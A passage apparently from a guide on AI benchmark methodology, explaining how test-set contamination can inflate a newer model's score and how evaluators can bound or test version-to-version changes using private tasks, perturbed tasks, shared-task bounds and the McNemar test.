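If the tasks or their solutions appeared online after the first evaluation, the developer may have included them in later training data, perhaps by accident. This can raise a newer checkpoint's score even if the test hasn't changed. Testing a control model can't detect this, because its weights date from before the second evaluation, so it can't have learned anything since. The gain would be counted in the 3 points still attributed to the system.

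To check whether exposure to the published tasks raised the newer version's score, the evaluator needs tasks that stayed private. Suppose the newer version gains 12 points on the published tasks and 3 on the private ones. Exposure could then explain about 9 of the 12 points. The two sets should contain the same kind of task and be about equally hard for the old version, because otherwise a general improvement might help more on one set. The evaluator can also change the names or numbers in the published tasks without changing how they are solved. The score should then drop if the model memorized the old answers, but stay about the same if it learned how to solve such problems.

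Anchor tasks are especially vulnerable because evaluators use them for years.

### When the old version is gone

Even if nobody can run the old version again, its saved results can narrow the possible explanations. Suppose the same scores of 52 and 61 come from tests with 100 tasks each. The new test keeps 80 tasks unchanged, with the same harness and settings, and replaces the other 20.

If the records show that the old version solved 44 of the 80 shared tasks, it would have scored between 44 and 64 on the new test, depending on how many of the 20 new tasks it could solve. The new version scored 61, so it is between 3 points worse and 17 points better. If only the old total of 52 is available, the old version could have solved anywhere from 32 to 52 of the shared tasks. It could then have scored anywhere from 32 to 72 on the new test, which puts the effect of the new version between −11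 and +29. Allowing for chance would widen these ranges further.

The evaluator can narrow the range with an assumption. Suppose the newer version solved 49 of the shared tasks and 12 of the new ones. If the old version would have solved at most 12 of the new tasks, its score would have been at most 56, and the newer version is at least 5 points better. This assumption is plausible if the developer trained the newer version to be better at this kind of work, but updates can also make a model worse at some tasks. The evaluator should therefore report the wider range first and state the assumption beside the narrower one.

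A direct comparison on the 80 shared tasks doesn't need that assumption. The newer version solved 5 more of them, a lead of about 6 percentage points, and the exact McNemar test can show whether chance would often produce such a lead. The result applies only to those 80 tasks, and if they became public between the two evaluations, part of the lead may come from training on them.
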